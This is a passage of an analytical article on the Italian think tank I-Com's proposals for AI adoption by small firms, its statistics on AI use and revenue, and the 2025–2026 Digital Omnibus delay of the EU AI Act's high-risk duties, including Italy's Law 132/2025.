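Firms would pay perhaps 10% or 20% of the cost so that they took the audit seriously. A firm that had used a voucher would be excluded for a period such as two years, so that the money reached more companies. The proposal did not include an estimate of the scheme's total cost or cite a trial of it, so its value for money is unknown.

They also wanted tax credits for AI training in firms of every size, because they attributed the small number of firms using AI more to a lack of skills than to a lack of data or models. The government's planned incentives covered only training in skills for the green transition, up to 5% of an investment. They called leaving out digital skills an enormous mistake. In response to Prime Minister Giorgia Meloni's worries about jobs, they proposed free online courses for the wider public under the G7, which Italy chaired in 2024. Research centres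 and technology companies would donate the teaching and platforms.

They wanted the existing tax credits to favour software, research and training, which work best together, and to add network equipment to the list of eligible purchases. They cited the growing importance of AI and connected devices. The change would also have helped telecoms companies, several of which had been partners in I-Com's October 2023 report.

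The remaining proposals concern cooperation. Public bodies should buy more AI and reserve a share of contracts for start-ups and innovative small firms, which could then sell their products more widely. Local innovation centres, chambers of commerce and universities should work together to identify the skills firms lack, especially in outlying provinces. Small firms should be able to share data, computing power and researchers, and use larger organisations' infrastructure, because few could afford all of this alone.

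## Applying the Act: competitiveness, AI use by firms and the 2026 delay

After the EU adopted the AI Act, I-Com turned from the law's wording to how many firms use AI and why others do not. In 2023, about 8% of EU firms and 5% of Italian firms used it. In a study da Empoli presented in Brussels in July 2025, I-Com put the shares at 13.48% and 8.2%, which placed Italy fourth from last among the 27 member states. Both shares had grown by roughly two thirds in a year, but the gap between them had widened from three percentage points to more than five.

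### Who counts as a user

The Italian figures come from *Imprese e ICT* (2025), published by Istat, the national statistics office. Istat counts a firm as an AI user if it has at least ten workers and at least one of seven AI technologies. A company with a single transcription program therefore counts the same as a factory that runs its robots with AI. The figures exclude companies with fewer than ten workers, which are the great majority in Italy.

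In 2024, 6.9% of firms with 10 to 49 workers used AI, compared with 32.5% of those with 250 or more. Da Empoli wanted help to go first to companies with fewer than 50 employees. He said in June 2025 that at the current pace Italy would miss its 2030 target, which I-Com puts at 60% of firms using AI.

Adoption then sped up. Da Empoli and Luca Gatto, who co-wrote a guide to AI for companies, put the share at 16.4% for 2025 in an interview with Rusconi, in *Artificial Intelligence in Italian SMEs, the challenge of skills and governance*. That is double the 2024 share. If it kept rising by 8.2 points a year, it would reach about 57% in 2030, so Italy would still miss the target, as da Empoli forecast, but only narrowly. The shortfall could be larger if the firms that have not yet started using AI are the hardest to persuade.

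### The study with TeamSystem

Da Empoli made his forecast at the launch of I-Com's *L'impresa dell'IA* (2025), a study of how smaller Italian firms could use AI to compete. I-Com produced it with the software company TeamSystem and presented it at the Chamber of Deputies on 17 June 2025. This study is separate from the one for the Brussels event two weeks later.

The study has two main parts. For the first, I-Com analysed Istat's records on about 18,000 firms. For the second, it surveyed 156 small and medium-sized companies in 16 regions, with the help of the small-business arm of Confindustria, Italy's main industry federation. Newspapers often ran the results together, although the percentages describe different groups:

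| Finding | Share | Group |
|---|---|---|
| Use AI (2024) | 8.2% | Italian firms with at least 10 workers |
| Name skills as the main obstacle | 67.4% | Surveyed firms already using AI |
| Name resistance to change | 34.8% | Surveyed firms already using AI |
| Rate their own skills as poor, very poor or absent | 61.5% | Survey respondents |
| Have started training | 12.4% | Survey respondents |
| Want tax incentives | 69.3% | Survey respondents |
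| Want training paid for by the government | 67.9% | Survey respondents |

About a third of the surveyed companies already used AI, so the 67.4% represents only some 30 to 35 firms. That third is four times the national rate, which suggests that companies interested in AI were more likely to answer. The survey is therefore weak evidence about firms that have never tried AI. I-Com also interviewed seven AI vendors, who blamed the same skills shortage and managers' poor knowledge of the tools. Cost appears only indirectly, in the demand for tax incentives.

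Da Empoli called for a "positive shock" from the state, combining incentives and training. He thought skills were perhaps the main thing missing. The study's other recommendations included simpler rules for the existing Transition 5.0 tax credit scheme and incentives suited to software that firms rent as a service. There is a reasonable case for such incentives, since renting spares small firms the upfront cost, but they would also benefit TeamSystem, which sells software in that form.

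### A 12% difference in revenue

I-Com's best-known result is that firms using AI in 2024 had 12% more revenue than others of the same sector, size and area, after accounting for how far each firm used other digital technologies. These controls rule out some simple explanations, such as AI users being larger, but they do not show that AI produced the extra revenue.

Suppose two furniture makers near Udine each employ 80 people. One wins a large export order in 2023 and spends part of the money on a data analyst, who introduces AI in 2024. Its revenue that year is higher than its neighbour's, but the order came before the AI. Good management could also explain why a firm that uses AI has higher revenue, since it can both raise sales and make the firm quicker to try new tools.

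Firms may also change other things when they buy AI. In a Luiss Business School study described in LaPresse's *AI study* (2026), researchers estimated that AI can add up to one percentage point a year to labour productivity growth in the United States, compared with about 0.3 in Europe. They stressed the training and reorganisation that go with the software. If the Udine firm retrained its staff at the same time, the 12% would include the effect of the training.

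A stronger study would follow the same firms before and after they adopted AI. The vouchers for technology audits that da Empoli and colleagues proposed in March 2024 could provide an even better test. If there were too few vouchers for all applicants and the government allocated them by lottery, researchers could compare the firms that received one with those that didn't.

I-Com also estimated that Italian firms would gain about €1,299 billion in revenue if 60% of them used AI. This is hard to accept, because going from 8.2% to 60% of some 246,000 firms would add about 127,000 users, and each would have to gain around €10 million. Federico Mollicone, a member of parliament, cited the same average gain at the launch. If €10 million is 12% of a firm's revenue, the firm must earn about €85 million in total, far more than a typical company with 20 workers. Unless the estimate covers several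 years, I-Com seems to have applied an average inflated by large firms to thousands of small ones. The estimate also doesn't account for customers that firms may win from each other.

### Can these figures show the effect of the Act?

Figures on AI use by firms can show very little about the Act's effects so far, because the high-risk duties, the most expensive part of the law, did not apply in 2023, 2024 or 2025. The Act also cannot explain why Italy is behind its neighbours, since the same regulation covers the whole EU, yet close to 30% of firms in the Nordic countries used AI in 2024. Skills, firm size and national policy are more likely explanations.

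The Act could still hold back every member state at once, or deter companies that expect costs later. To find out, researchers would need to compare firms inside and outside the EU before and after the high-risk duties take effect, ideally in activities those duties will cover, such as recruitment.

When Rusconi asked whether companies might see the Act as a brake, da Empoli and Gatto called this "a real risk", whether or not the law actually holds them back. They thought firms without much legal help were especially likely to see it that way, and blamed the many ambiguities in such a long text. A shop that uses AI to forecast how much bread to order has almost no duties under the Act, but the owner may not know that. Clear guidance would help this shop more than an amendment.

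### The Brussels breakfast with Microsoft

I-Com discussed enforcement more directly at the Brussels breakfast it held with Microsoft on 2 July 2025. Microsoft's head of policy spoke first. The company sells AI and cloud services, so it had a commercial interest in how many firms use AI and in how the EU applies the Act.

According to I-Com's *Policy Breakfast on The impact of AI on EU competitiveness*, da Empoli presented a study contrasting Italy's strengths, its 14 supercomputers and wide use of cloud computing, with the small share of firms using AI. Malgorzata Nikowska, who heads the unit for AI innovation and policy coordination in the Commission's digital department, gave the keynote speech. She argued that the EU should fully implement rules such as the AI Act before talking about simplifying them.

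The other speakers had different priorities. Alberto La Bella of Italy's representation to the EU wanted more venture capital for AI. Vasco Pereira da Silva of Allied for Startups, a lobby group for young companies, asked for rules that support technical progress. Stefano Cavedagna, an MEP from the conservative ECR group, cited Bologna as an example of Italian and European innovation.

I-Com also reported a consensus that many smaller European firms were fully committed to complying with the Act, which they saw as a way to compete on equal terms with bigger rivals. The claim came out of an event held with one of those rivals, and I-Com did not name the smaller firms or cite a survey. A company can also be willing to comply without having the staff or technical standards it needs.

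### The Digital Omnibus on AI

On 19 November 2025, less than five months after Nikowska's speech, the Commission proposed to change the law through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliamentary Research Service [EPRS], 2026). It explained that member states had been slow to set up national authorities and assessment bodies, and that the harmonised standards were still missing (European Commission, 2025). It warned that these delays could raise companies' compliance costs.

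MEPs approved the final text by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, as Global Compact Network's *AI law* reports. The Council approved it on 29 June 2026, according to the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore. The amendment entered into force on 27 July, six days before many of the high-risk duties were due to start.

Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, for systems on the list of sensitive uses, such as the Milan company's CV-screening tool. They begin on 2 August 2028, a year later than first planned, for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices.

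The amendment also makes lasting changes. It extends the simplified paperwork for small firms to "small mid-caps", companies too large to meet the EU's definition of a small or medium-sized business but with fewer than 750 employees. Outside assessors must accept the simplified form. An assessment body that needs approval under several product laws can make one application, which should ease the shortage of assessors. The Commission can reduce duplicate requirements under the AI Act where another product law already protects people at least as well.

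To check its tool for bias against some groups, the Milan company may need to know applicants' ethnic origin, but EU privacy law tightly restricts the use of such data. The amended text that the Future of Life Institute reproduces allows the company to use the data if no other data, including artificial data, would be enough. The company must protect the records, keep them from other parties and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

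### For and against the delay

Companies argued for more time mainly because the standards were missing. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026), a paper from the technology industry's European association, argued that a delay would remove artificial time pressure and let lawmakers examine whether the Act works in practice. Without a standard, the Milan company would have to decide for itself how to prove that its tool is accurate enough. It might have to repeat the work when the standard came out, which a large company can afford but a small one may not.

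Italian business groups favoured simplification but asked for more. Confindustria (2026) supported the general approach and called for greater legal certainty and more proportionate duties. Confartigianato (2026), which represents craft and small businesses, wanted lawmakers to "think small first" and reminded them how much small firms had already invested in complying with EU data rules. The same concern applies to the AI Act, because companies that prepared on time benefit least from a delay.

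Civil society groups objected to the postponement and to an exemption for industrial machinery, according to L'Indipendente's *L'AI Act ancora non c'è ma Bruxelles ha già allentato le norme* (2026). The article calls the high-risk requirements the beating heart of the Act, and the delay an eternity given how fast AI develops. The delay affects job applicants because, until December 2027, the Act does not oblige the Milan company to test its program for discrimination, although ordinary equality and privacy law still applies.

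Under Article 111 of the Act, a high-risk system already on the market when the duties begin is covered only if its design later changes significantly, with a separate deadline for systems meant for public authorities. The delay therefore leaves more products outside the rules even after it ends, and gives providers a reason to launch before the duties begin.

The missing standards are a good argument for a short postponement, because companies could not fix that problem themselves, but a weaker one for a delay that continues after the standards are ready. The new dates are also fixed, so if the standards are late again, companies will be in the same position in December 2027. Meanwhile, the rest of the law is going ahead, and rules on supervision and transparency, backed by fines, took effect on 2 August 2026. The lawyers Tuffarelli and La Porta (2026) advise companies to keep listing and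 classifying their AI systems without waiting for the later deadlines.

### Italy's own law

Italy passed its AI law, Law 132/2025, between the breakfast and the Commission's proposal. It divides the main supervisory work between two government agencies. The Agency for Digital Italy (AgID) approves the outside bodies that assess high-risk products, while the National Cybersecurity Agency supervises the market and can carry out inspections and impose fines. AgID's director, Mario Nobile, had said at I-Com's June event that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, were not off-the-shelf products and that companies and public offices would have to change how they work to use them.

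At the same event Mollicone praised the billion euros in the bill, which he said would put Italy among Europe's leading investors in AI. But that money is for companies that develop the technology, while the firms in I-Com's survey mostly wanted tax incentives and training. The law therefore does more for Italian AI developers than for small manufacturers that do not know how to use AI. Mollicone had tabled a separate bill to encourage AI in small firms, and cited I-Com's report in support of the idea.

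No comment by da Empoli or I-Com on the omnibus, on Law 132/2025 as adopted or on its choice of authorities is readily available. Da Empoli's more recent columns, summarised on his author page at the news site Formiche.net, *Stefano da Empoli*, deal with the wider competition. In April 2026 he argued that employers should encourage workers to use AI, drawing on a Brookings Institution survey of the United States and six European countries. In June, after the United States restricted access to advanced models from the AI company Anthropic, he warned against the easy appeal of technological sovereignty and blamed Europe's lag mainly on internal obstacles. Those could include regulation as well as scarce capital or skills, so it is unclear from this whether he supported the delay.
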